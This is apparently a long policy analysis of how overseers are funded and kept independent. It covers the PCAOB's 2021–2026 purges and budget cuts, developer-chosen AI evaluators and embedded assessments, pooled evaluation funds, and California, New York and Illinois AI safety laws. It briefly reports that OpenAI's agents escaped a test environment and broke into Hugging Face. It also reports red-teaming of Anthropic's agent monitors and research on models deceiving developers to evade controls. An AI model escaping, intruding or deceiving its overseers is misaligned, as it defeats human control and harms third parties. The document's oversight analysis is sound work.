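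Every SEC chair appointed since 2017 has replaced the head of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The 2017 change came after board staff leaked confidential information to a firm they oversaw, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. SEC ousts head of accounting watchdog* (2021). The SEC chair, Jay Clayton, appointed five new members, led by William Duhnke. In 2021, under a new chair, the SEC dismissed Duhnke with immediate effect. It also sought candidates for all five seats, although three members had terms running to 2023, 2024 and 2025, as Morrison (2021) noted in *SEC Removes PCAOB Chair, Seeks Entirely New Board*. Two Republican commissioners called the dismissal a "troubling precedent".

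Duhnke's successor, Erica Williams, imposed the largest penalties in the board's history. In July 2025 the next SEC chair, Paul Atkins, announced that he had accepted her offer to resign. Ho (2025) reported in *SEC Chief Atkins Ousts Williams as PCAOB Chair Amid Regulatory Shift* that, according to a person close to the matter, Atkins had asked her to go. Williams told Accounting Today that she served "at the pleasure of the Commission".

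That summer, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the board and transferred its work to the SEC. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that this was a policy change and did not belong in a budget bill, and the provision was removed before the Senate voted, as Journal of Accountancy's *PCAOB chair to resign* reports.

The SEC then used its power over the budget. The day after Williams left, Atkins (2025) said he expected the commission to consider members' pay when it reviewed the 2026 budget. Board members first proposed a 20 per cent cut, according to CFO Brew's *PCAOB budget and salaries slashed* (2026). In December they voted unanimously for much deeper cuts, which the SEC (2026) approved in January.

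| | Before | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total budget | $399.7 million | $362.1 million | −9.4% |
| Support fee | $374.9 million | $306.0 million | −18.4% |
| Chair's salary | $672,676 | about $323,000 | −52% |
| Other members' salary | $546,891 | about $317,000 | −42% |

There was a case for cutting pay, since the members had earned far more than most senior officials and Atkins described the support fee as in effect a tax on listed companies. But the Act sets staff pay by comparison with the private sector, as Crenshaw had pointed out, and the high salaries were partly meant to attract experienced auditors. The board also expected to lose 47 of its 864 staff during 2026, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB slashes 2026 budget, board member salaries in historic move*. A body funded this way would score well on Gilardi's index for its source of money, but a government appointee who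 wanted a smaller board was able to shrink this one within six months.

At the end of January 2026, the SEC (2026) named a new chair, Jim Logothetis, and three other new members to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Four of the board's five seats had then changed hands since the previous July. Logothetis spent forty years at EY, which the board inspects every year, and retired in 2019. That background gives him expertise as well as old loyalties. He has since asked staff to identify which parts of a delayed quality-control standard the board could drop, and he supports rethinking the inspections, according to Mondaq's *PCAOB Requests Public Comment On Strategic Priorities* (2026).

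The SEC has also begun hiring for its own group to investigate auditors. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) took this as a sign that the board might lose its leading role in punishing them. A practical argument for giving the SEC that role is that the board must keep its cases confidential until they end, so audit firms drag them out. The board still had an enforcement division in November 2026, when it reorganised it into five specialised units (Ceresney, June and Flinn, *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement*, 2026).

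It is too early to measure how the new leadership has affected audits. Removal at will did not always favour the industry, since Senators Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders had called for the 2021 dismissal because they thought the board was too weak. Full security of tenure would have protected Duhnke as well as Williams. The Act's original rule might have allowed the SEC to dismiss a chair who neglected enforcement while protecting one who pursued it, though the SEC would have had to prove the neglect.

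Kalkar and colleagues propose a similar levy for AI. Developers would pay a compulsory fee into a fund, and the fund's administrator would choose and pay the evaluators. This goes further than Sarbanes-Oxley did for auditors. They also want a public body to approve the fund's budget and fees each year, as the SEC does for the PCAOB. A government that disliked the evaluators' findings could then cut their funding in the same way. Kalkar and colleagues recommend a reserve, which would delay the damage, but a fee fixed by a legal formula for several years would be harder to cut.

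## Evaluators that AI developers choose and pay

Frontier developers do not yet pay into any such fund. Kalkar and colleagues write that an outside evaluation usually happens because a developer has agreed to host it or has commissioned and paid for it. Several states have passed laws that will require or register auditors, and leading developers accepted independent evaluation in a White House accord in September 2026, but developers still choose their evaluators.

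### Testing by invitation

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessment as a way for experts invited by the company to confirm or add to its safety claims. Before releasing its o3 model in 2025, OpenAI gave early and near-final versions to three private evaluators, according to its answers to a Future of Life Institute survey (2025). They were METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which measures what AI systems can do without human help; Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers; and Pattern Labs, a security firm now called Irregular.

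AI developers set conditions when they invite outside evaluators. In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI gave METR remote access to the model, including a version without the usual safeguards, and to the model's unedited reasoning. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication, and METR disclosed this requirement at the top of the post.

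An evaluator can test some models without permission. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists a 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese families of models, as having no company involvement. It lists the evaluations of OpenAI's recent models and of Claude Opus 5.5 as partnerships. When a developer keeps its model private, uninvited testers can use only what the public can use, and only after release.

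The evaluators also have different sources of funding. METR is a non-profit funded by donations. It said in 2025 that AI companies had not paid it for its evaluations, although they had given it free model access and computing credits. Apollo Research started in 2023 with philanthropic grants. Irregular is a business whose customers include developers, and it raised 80 million dollars from investors in 2025. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, called philanthropic money unpredictable and too small to support the field. They also warned that many evaluators are small enough to depend on one company's contracts, and that some staff own shares in a developer or may later want a job there.

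Refusing fees, as METR does, protects an evaluator from losing income over an unfavorable report, but the developer can still decline to invite it back. Rumman Chowdhury, one of Kalkar's co-authors, made this point in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, saying evaluators know that their privileged access "comes at a cost".

### Evaluators inside the building

Remote tests reveal little about how a developer uses its own models internally. In an embedded assessment, evaluators usually work in the developer's offices, with employee-like access to systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early cases. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and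 August, METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, carried out an investigation at OpenAI after OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

OpenAI first offered the investigators two days on site, but they eventually had six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators could not query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. The investigators also had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, described the agents' output as often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

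OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI's feedback, but said that nothing important to their conclusions was lost apart from the redacted material. They stood by the findings and praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them. But evaluators can face pressure whether or not they take a fee, and METR and Redwood said that a worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

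### The promises of September 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators on a continuing basis and said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised evaluators "employee-like access", and the company said they should have "editorial independence".

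As late as 5 October, however, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said that it wanted only to redact confidential information and that evaluators could disclose any major redactions.

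Anthropic's distinction gives the most freedom to evaluators that already have a relationship with the company and a reason to protect it, while new evaluators, which have less to lose, must accept a veto.

Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced a larger commercial partnership with Accenture, including a joint business group and training on its Claude models for about 30,000 Accenture staff. Accenture therefore makes money by helping other companies adopt Claude, and a damaging report from Faculty could hurt Accenture's sales. American rules on auditor independence bar most direct business relationships between an accounting firm and a company it audits, but no comparable rule covers AI evaluators. When Anthropic announced the evaluation arrangement, it and Faculty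 were still working out what Faculty could see and how it would report. Faculty's chief executive told Reuters that independence and transparency were critical.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the company's first embedded assessors. The first three are evaluators, while Goodfire sells tools for studying what happens inside a model. The table draws on that announcement, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Mother Jones, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

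| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI picks the staff they can interview and can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual-property reasons |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training that rewards desired behaviour), and possibly the company's monitoring | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access; narrower scope than METR had proposed |
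| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks; only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and publishes some findings |

Critics said this fell well short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, objected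 that OpenAI had dictated different terms to each assessor.

Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but agreed that the pilot did not fulfill Altman's promise. He thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator that might be bought by its client has a conflict of interest that a rule about fees would not cover.

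The publication terms are more encouraging. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

Interviews are subject to a stricter rule. If an employee tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule guards against gossip and honest mistakes, but it also lets OpenAI keep a true statement out of the report if no other evidence of it exists.

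### Standards written by evaluators

The AI Evaluator Forum published a set of minimum conditions, AEF-1, in December 2025. Kalkar and colleagues report that under AEF-1, people should not evaluate a company if they or their immediate family directly own shares in it. This rule could exclude some of the most experienced candidates, because former employees of AI companies often cannot sell their shares for some time. It would not exclude someone who hopes to work for the company later.

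In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that staff wait before moving between auditors and developers. Standard contract terms would stop developers from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They also propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, with the government giving final approval to its standards. They are more cautious about payment, calling for urgent work on alternatives that would make auditors less dependent on their clients.

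They also propose four levels of assurance. At the first, which they describe as the best of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the top two levels are not yet feasible. In the model of the developer's choice, an honest auditor makes truthful reporting more likely, but an auditor with such limited access may still be unlikely to find a breach.

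Charnock and colleagues describe a better form of access, in which evaluators would work at the developer continuously and see whatever its own risk assessors see. The developer would have to give a reason for refusing any request. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least every quarter and say whether any redactions matter to their conclusions. Unresolved problems would go to the developer's board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. This is much more access than six weeks at OpenAI with a list of approved interviewees.

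Evaluators have written many of these rules. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists authors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and staff of METR and Transluce also helped write AEF-1. Evaluators know the practical obstacles better than most people, but their organisations benefit from more demand for audits and from standards they already meet.

### Taking the choice away from the developer

Under the pooled fund that Kalkar and colleagues propose, an evaluation would go through these steps:

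1. A designation body decides which evaluators qualify and for what kind of work. It vets their security and later inspects a sample of their work, but does no evaluations itself.
2. The law makes developers pay into the fund in advance. The fee depends on the expected workload. A separately governed administrator collects the money.
3. Qualified evaluators bid for each job with a plan that names the model version, the methods and the evidence they need. A committee whose members serve fixed terms oversees the assignment. It compares prices only among bidders with the necessary expertise and security. The developer can object to an evaluator over a documented conflict or lack of qualifications, but cannot pick the replacement.
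4. If the developer refuses a request for information, it has to suggest an alternative. An arbitrator makes a binding decision if the two sides cannot agree. The evaluator may also report that it had too little evidence, so a developer cannot pass by withholding information.
5. The administrator pays as the evaluator completes agreed stages of the work, whatever the result. It does not see the findings.
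6. The developer and the designation body receive the full report. A regulator or court receives it too if the developer has to correct something. The public gets a short statement of what the evaluator examined, the overall result and its limitations.

A protected reserve would pay for repeat tests, and neither the developer nor the original evaluator could veto them. This resembles the back-checks in Gujarat, which the state never adopted. Under the plan, evaluators would win further work based on how the designation body judges the quality of their reports, and they could not sell the developer advice on fixing the problems they find.

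The plan concentrates power in the designation body. The body would judge the evaluators' work, and the administrator that assigns evaluators would operate under it, though with its own governance. A government that controlled the body could favour lenient evaluators without interfering with the fund's money. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that it may be wise to insulate the body from political changes, and that it need not be part of government. Under the plan, the public would also learn less than from the detailed reports that Charnock and colleagues want. Most of the institutions the plan needs do not exist yet. Kalkar and her co-authors also have an interest in the matter, since they work for organisations in the evaluation business.

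Koivula and Tlaie's AI Assessment Fund would be quicker to set up because it needs no law. Developers would contribute voluntarily, perhaps 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. For companies spending 19 to 100 billion dollars, that is roughly 10 to 50 million dollars a year each, which Koivula and Tlaie compare to the audit fees of large American companies. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay the evaluators, and move them to a different developer after a set period. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would bring the first members together and provide the initial money.

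Paying evaluators from a fund that developers contribute to would remove the direct contract between a developer and its evaluator, but a developer that disliked the results could stop contributing. If only a handful of companies paid in, losing one could force the fund to cut its work, and its managers would know that when they chose evaluators. A developer could also stay in the fund but refuse to give evaluators access.

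Meta has already tried a form of voluntary funding that is harder to withdraw. Its Oversight Board, which hears users' appeals against the company's decisions about posts, gets its money through an irrevocable trust that initially received 130 million dollars over six years, according to Kalkar and colleagues. The trust, rather than Meta, holds the board members' contracts, and a separate group of trustees with fixed terms must agree before anyone ends one. Meta therefore cannot take back money it has given or dismiss a member on its own. But the board relies on further payments from Meta, which most recently announced additional funding in May 2026. A similar trust for AI evaluators would protect them less as the next payment approached. A developer could reduce this problem by committing several years of funding at once and renewing it long before it ran out.

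### Would a pooled fund work for AI?

A fund can assign evaluators only if there are enough of them. Hatheway (2026) points out in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers who can evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, and nearly 70 per cent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Some developers and evaluators have discussed a rule that would stop a team embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time, which would make the shortage worse. As long as developers pay for evaluations, the rule would also leave each team dependent on a single client.

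A pooled fund would remove that dependence, because it would pay a team whichever developer the team evaluated. Kalkar and colleagues also propose spending part of the fund on training and on helping new evaluators enter the field. Like Brundage and colleagues, they would let several organisations combine their expertise on one job. These measures would take years to produce many more evaluators, so at first the administrator might have only one or two qualified teams to choose from. Even then, the developer could not reject a team for being too strict.

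Developers also have good reason to worry about security, because a stolen model could be dangerous as well as costly, and a fund would send in evaluators they had not chosen. Charnock and colleagues reply that on-site work is safer than remote access to the same material, because the developer can supervise the evaluators and limit what they take away. Banks and nuclear plants already admit inspectors on similar terms. In Kalkar's plan, the designation body would vet each team, and evaluators who mishandled secrets would lose their designation and could face legal action.

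Deciding what to keep secret is harder when the evidence of a danger is itself a trade secret. An evaluator might find that a new training method makes a model more deceptive, and the developer might regard that method as its most valuable secret. Kalkar and colleagues propose sending the full report to the designation body and publishing only a summary. This protects the secret and still informs someone outside the company, but the public would have to trust the designation body to act. A developer can also supervise an evaluation too closely, since employees are unlikely to speak frankly about their employer's safety failures if a colleague is watching the interview.

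Changing who pays evaluators would do little to change the outlook that many of them share with developers. Kalkar and colleagues cite researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, who found that many evaluators move in the same social and professional circles as developers' staff and think about AI risks in similar ways. These evaluators would probably receive most of the fund's early assignments. Kalkar and colleagues worry mainly that they will concentrate on catastrophic risks and neglect everyday harms. That focus may be an advantage for commitments about catastrophic risk, provided the evaluators do not also share the developers' confidence in their safeguards. Kalkar and colleagues would bring in specialists from other fields and have evaluators record their plans before testing, so that others could check whether they had looked only for what they expected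 to find.

A philanthropic foundation that expects AI to cause a catastrophe may prefer evaluators who agree, and a donor may own shares in a developer. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, is one model for limiting a funder's influence. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry jointly fund it, and separate committees, independent of the sponsors and each other, oversee the research and review the results. The two sponsors often want opposite answers, which makes it harder for either to shape the findings unnoticed. For AI evaluators, a compulsory fund would reduce the need for donations, but it would not change what the evaluators already believe. Kalkar and colleagues concede that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify than financial ones. Until someone finds a good way to measure them, the reserve for repeat tests could fund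 a team with different backers to check some of the results.

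## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Unlike requests from evaluators, state laws are binding on AI developers. In September 2025 California's governor signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the country's first law on frontier AI safety, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It took effect in January 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026 and that it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that SB 315 goes further than the other two laws by requiring developers to hire an outside auditor every year.

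### What developers must publish and obey

The three laws overlap heavily. They cover models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and they place most duties on "large" developers, which have yearly revenue above 500 million dollars. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) list the same ten topics for a safety framework. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks and transparency reports that California and New York require as identical. A large developer has to:

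- publish a safety framework, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its security for unreleased models and its handling of risks from internal use;
- follow that framework;
- publish a report with each new model that summarises the risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part;
- tell the state about critical safety incidents, in New York and Illinois within 72 hours.

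The duty to follow the framework matters most, because it makes a company's own promises enforceable. But developers write their own frameworks and can change them, so the laws are more effective against a developer that secretly breaks its promises than one that openly weakens them. None of the laws sets a level of risk at which a company must hold a model back, and in New York and Illinois a developer that changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The developer in the biological weapons example could therefore raise its threshold, release the model the next day and explain the change a few weeks later. It would still have to summarise the test results at release, and it could not mislead the public about whether it had followed its framework.

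### An elected enforcer and an appointed office

In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, but reports from developers mostly go to someone other than the attorney general. The California column of this table draws on a California Legislature bill analysis and a CalMatters summary, and the other two columns draw on the acts themselves.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
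|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to follow a framework begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Who sues for penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| What pays for administration | State budget | Charge on large developers | Charge on large developers |
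| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |

Voters in each state elect the attorney general for four years, and the governor cannot dismiss one for suing a developer. Removing one early takes a step as drastic as impeachment, so their tenure is much more secure than that of members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). But attorneys general need campaign money and often want higher office, so they may prefer cases that voters notice, which are unlikely to include a missed threshold in a technical document. They also handle many other matters, from consumer fraud to pollution, and none of these laws gives them a staff of AI specialists.

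New York's oversight office is better placed to build that expertise. It can write detailed rules, ask for more reporting, and fine a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to register. But it has weaker protection from politicians. The office reports to the superintendent of financial services, whom the governor appoints with the state senate's consent and can remove. The RAISE Act gives the head of the office neither a fixed term nor protection from removal.

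New York's division of duties could also let a governor shield a developer. The original bill would have let the attorney general read developers' unredacted safety protocols, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In the final version, developers send their reports to the new office, which only has to consider passing them on to the attorney general. The governor could not stop the attorney general from suing, but could appoint a superintendent who was slow to share the evidence. Illinois reduces this risk by having incident reports go to the attorney general as well. Employees in California and Illinois can also go straight to the attorney general, and the law protects them from retaliation. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section of its own.

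### How the charge on developers works

New York's Department of Financial Services divides the full cost of administering the RAISE Act, direct and indirect, among large developers in "pro rata shares". Illinois's emergency management agency estimates its costs for the year, adds any shortfall from earlier years, and bills each large developer for its share. Neither act specifies how to calculate the shares. If an office cost $10 million and five developers were liable, an equal split would cost each $2 million, while a split by revenue would put most of the bill on one or two.

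Developers cannot negotiate this charge, and they may not operate a frontier model in either state without paying it. The funding is therefore protected from the companies, as the definition of protected funding requires. It is less protected from the government, because officials who answer to the governor decide how much work the office does, and neither act guarantees a minimum budget or a reserve. The PCAOB's 2026 budget showed that a levy does little to protect funding when the people in charge want to spend less.

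The charge also seems to fund mainly the reading of reports, and the acts do not earmark any of it for lawyers to sue developers. Illinois, however, puts the penalties it collects into a fund for the attorney general's projects, which gives the office a modest reason to win cases.

### Penalties of a few million dollars

A penalty of 1 million dollars is 0.2 per cent of yearly revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. A developer with yearly revenue of 20 billion dollars takes in 1 million dollars about every 26 minutes.

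In the earlier example, holding back a model cost 40 million dollars. At 1 million per violation, a developer would save money by breaking its commitment even if discovery, honest reporting and enforcement were certain. A court would have to find 40 separate violations in California, or 14 in New York or Illinois, before the penalties matched the cost of complying. This could happen if each day or each missed step counted separately, but the New York and Illinois acts have no rule for counting violations. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold must also report incidents, but the main penalties don't apply to them.

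Legislators had considered larger penalties. Late amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum from 10 million dollars to 1 million, according to another California Legislature analysis. New York's original figures were 10 million dollars for a first violation and 30 million for each later one, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. At those rates, two violations would have matched the 40 million in the example.

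Keeping the penalties low is defensible because each developer writes its own framework, and a heavy penalty for breaking it would encourage weaker or vaguer promises. Raising the penalties would work better if the state also set minimum contents for the framework, such as a capability level at which a developer must stop. Under the current laws, developers probably have more to fear from bad publicity, losing customers and lawsuits by people a model has harmed than from the fines.

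### Why the public record will be thin

Only California's framework duty applied during 2026. The first official figures are due from January 2027, when the state's Office of Emergency Services must begin annual reports on the incidents it has received, and the attorney general must also begin reporting annually, according to ZwillGen. The emergency office must anonymise and combine its information, and California exempts the incident reports themselves from public records requests, so the public will learn roughly how many incidents there were but not which developer had them. This secrecy protects security details and may make companies more willing to report, but it also removes the publicity that might have made up for small fines.

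The definition of an incident is narrow as well. Late changes to SB 53 limited some categories to events that actually cause harm. In New York and Illinois, an incident is critical if it involves:

- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) that causes death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a single event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over 1 billion dollars in damage;
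- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Under this definition, OpenAI might not have had to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, because nobody is known to have been hurt. The break-in would count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI itself and that deception showed a greater risk of catastrophe, which lawyers could dispute at length.

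Breaches of a framework will be hard to prove. A framework might, for example, promise extra safeguards for any model with "high" autonomy without naming the test for "high." If the developer decides that its new model falls below that level, an attorney general would have to persuade a court that the company had misread its own document. An outside auditor could help by recording, before any dispute, how the developer interpreted the term.

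### Illinois's yearly audit

From 1 January 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire a third-party auditor each year to check its compliance. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, an issuer-pays arrangement, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts on frontier model safety, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards, although the field has few.

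Under the act, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a "financial interest" in the other, but the act does not define the term. Kalkar and colleagues describe the law as requiring "financially independent" auditors, a phrase that does not appear in the act. The rule presumably bars an auditor from owning shares in the developer. It is less clear whether it covers a commercial partnership such as the one between Anthropic and Accenture. The prospect of next year's audit fee can hardly count as a financial interest, since the act expressly allows payment.

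The Illinois act lacks several protections that older audit systems have. An auditor can keep the same client indefinitely and sell it advice, unless the advice amounts to a financial interest. A developer can replace an auditor after a critical report without giving a reason. No public body approves auditors or repeats a sample of their work, and the act sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report. Gujarat required rotation and had a penalty for false reports before its reform, but its auditors still filed them.

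The audit covers the developer's compliance with the act's rules on frameworks and transparency, but not the quality of the framework. The auditor must still assess the company's internal controls in detail, disclose conflicts of interest and describe any material departures from the rules. It is entitled to see all the materials it reasonably needs, unredacted. The developer may require the auditor to read them on site and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits are a sensible way to protect trade secrets, but they make it harder for the auditor to defend its findings later.

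Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions, on grounds such as trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, and must justify them as far as it safely can. The act allows the redactions even if officials ask for access. It also exempts unredacted reports held by the state from public disclosure, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain some, perhaps during an investigation.

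A bad report has no automatic consequence, and the act does not require the developer to adopt the auditor's recommendations or pause a release. The attorney general can use the findings to sue for a breach of the framework, with a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation. The maximum penalty for skipping the audit is the same, so a developer with something serious to hide might skip it, as happened at many plants in Gujarat.

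According to the Daily Herald, lawmakers made amendments on auditors' qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of company secrets in response to concerns from Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the advocacy group Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency. Lawmakers also moved the effective date from 2027 to 2028, which gives auditors time to develop methods but means nobody can judge the results before late 2028 or 2029.

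### Approving auditors in California and Connecticut

Illinois requires developers to have audits but does not vet the auditors. California's SB 813, which the governor approved in September 2026, sets up a voluntary scheme in which the state's Government Operations Agency will vet auditors and designate them as independent verification organizations (IVOs), but no developer has to hire one. By January 2028 the agency must publish criteria for designation and procedures for suspending or ending it, for example because of a conflict of interest or a misleading audit report. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets an IVO take payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", as long as the fee does not depend on the result.

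Designation could still improve on the Illinois system, because losing it would make an IVO less valuable to clients. Each IVO must also report annually any changes in its funding sources that affect its independence. How well this works depends largely on the agency, whose head the governor appoints. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) describes a January 2026 draft that would have set up a separate state commission, and names Fathom, an organisation that promotes IVOs, as the bill's sponsor. The final law has no commission and no fee to pay for the work. It requires working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These engineers know the technology best, but they would be helping to write the tests for their employers' auditors.

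A companion law, Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405), creates a public registry in which AI auditors must enrol by 2029. CIO Dive reports that it will include standards for independence, transparency and integrity. A registry lets clients and officials see who is selling audits, whereas designation involves judging an auditor's quality.

Connecticut passed its own pilot in May 2026. Kalkar and colleagues report that the state's Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against state risk standards. Companies take part voluntarily, and those that pass can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases.

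### Should verification help a developer in court?

Audits in California and Connecticut are voluntary, and they cost money. An audit also produces a written list of faults that an injured person's lawyers might later obtain, so a developer that looks for problems could be worse off in court than one that never looked. The argument for giving developers some legal credit for a good audit is that it would correct this. It would also give judges and juries, who are unlikely to know much about testing AI models, an expert standard to start from.

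The credit could be worth more to a developer than the fines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing 2 billion dollars in damage, and that the injured parties would win half the time. The developer's expected liability would be 10 million dollars a year. If verification halved the injured parties' chance of winning, it would save the developer 5 million dollars a year, more than the largest penalty for any single violation in the three states.

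The shield's value to developers is also the main argument against it. If a certificate is worth millions, companies will be drawn to lenient verifiers and would shop for one as bond issuers shopped for ratings. Lawsuits are probably the largest financial threat that developers face over safety, so a generous shield could weaken deterrence overall even if it led to more audits. People harmed by a model would bear the losses from a careless audit, though they had no part in choosing the auditor. A certificate can also go out of date, because developers change their models often. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to a particular version of a system in a particular use.

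California's final law gives audited developers only weak legal protection. An earlier draft of SB 813 might have created a legal presumption in favour of certified developers, according to a summary on LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. Under the final law, the fact that a developer had an audit under an approved standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Read literally, this covers having an audit rather than passing one, so a court would still have to look at what the auditor found. The clause may do little to encourage audits, since a developer could probably have offered the same evidence anyway, but it also does little damage. Stronger protection would be easier to justify if someone other than the developer assigned the verifier and the protection lapsed whenever the model changed substantially.

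### Federal pre-emption

Federal law overrides, or pre-empts, state law where the two conflict or where Congress decides to take over a field. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that tried to limit state regulation of AI and put federal broadband money at risk for states that did not comply, as Government Technology reported. Such an order can pressure a state, but only Congress or a court can displace its laws. Illinois enacted its audit requirement seven months after the order, and California then adopted SB 813, with no one voting against it in the final Senate vote.

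Congress is the greater threat to these laws. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, would override some state laws on AI. It was still a draft as of October 2026, according to Kalkar and colleagues, and a separate federal bill on frontier models, introduced in July, had not advanced.

Supporters of pre-emption argue that developers sell the same model everywhere and should not have to satisfy fifty sets of rules. So far the burden seems modest, since the three states copied so much from one another. Illinois would also let a developer comply by meeting federal rules at least as strict as its own, including equivalent audits, while New York offers this only for incident reports. A federal law that replaced the state acts would end the attorneys general's power to enforce them, and Congress would have to decide whether to give enforcement to officials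 whom the president can dismiss.

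## The US Food and Drug Administration and its industry fees

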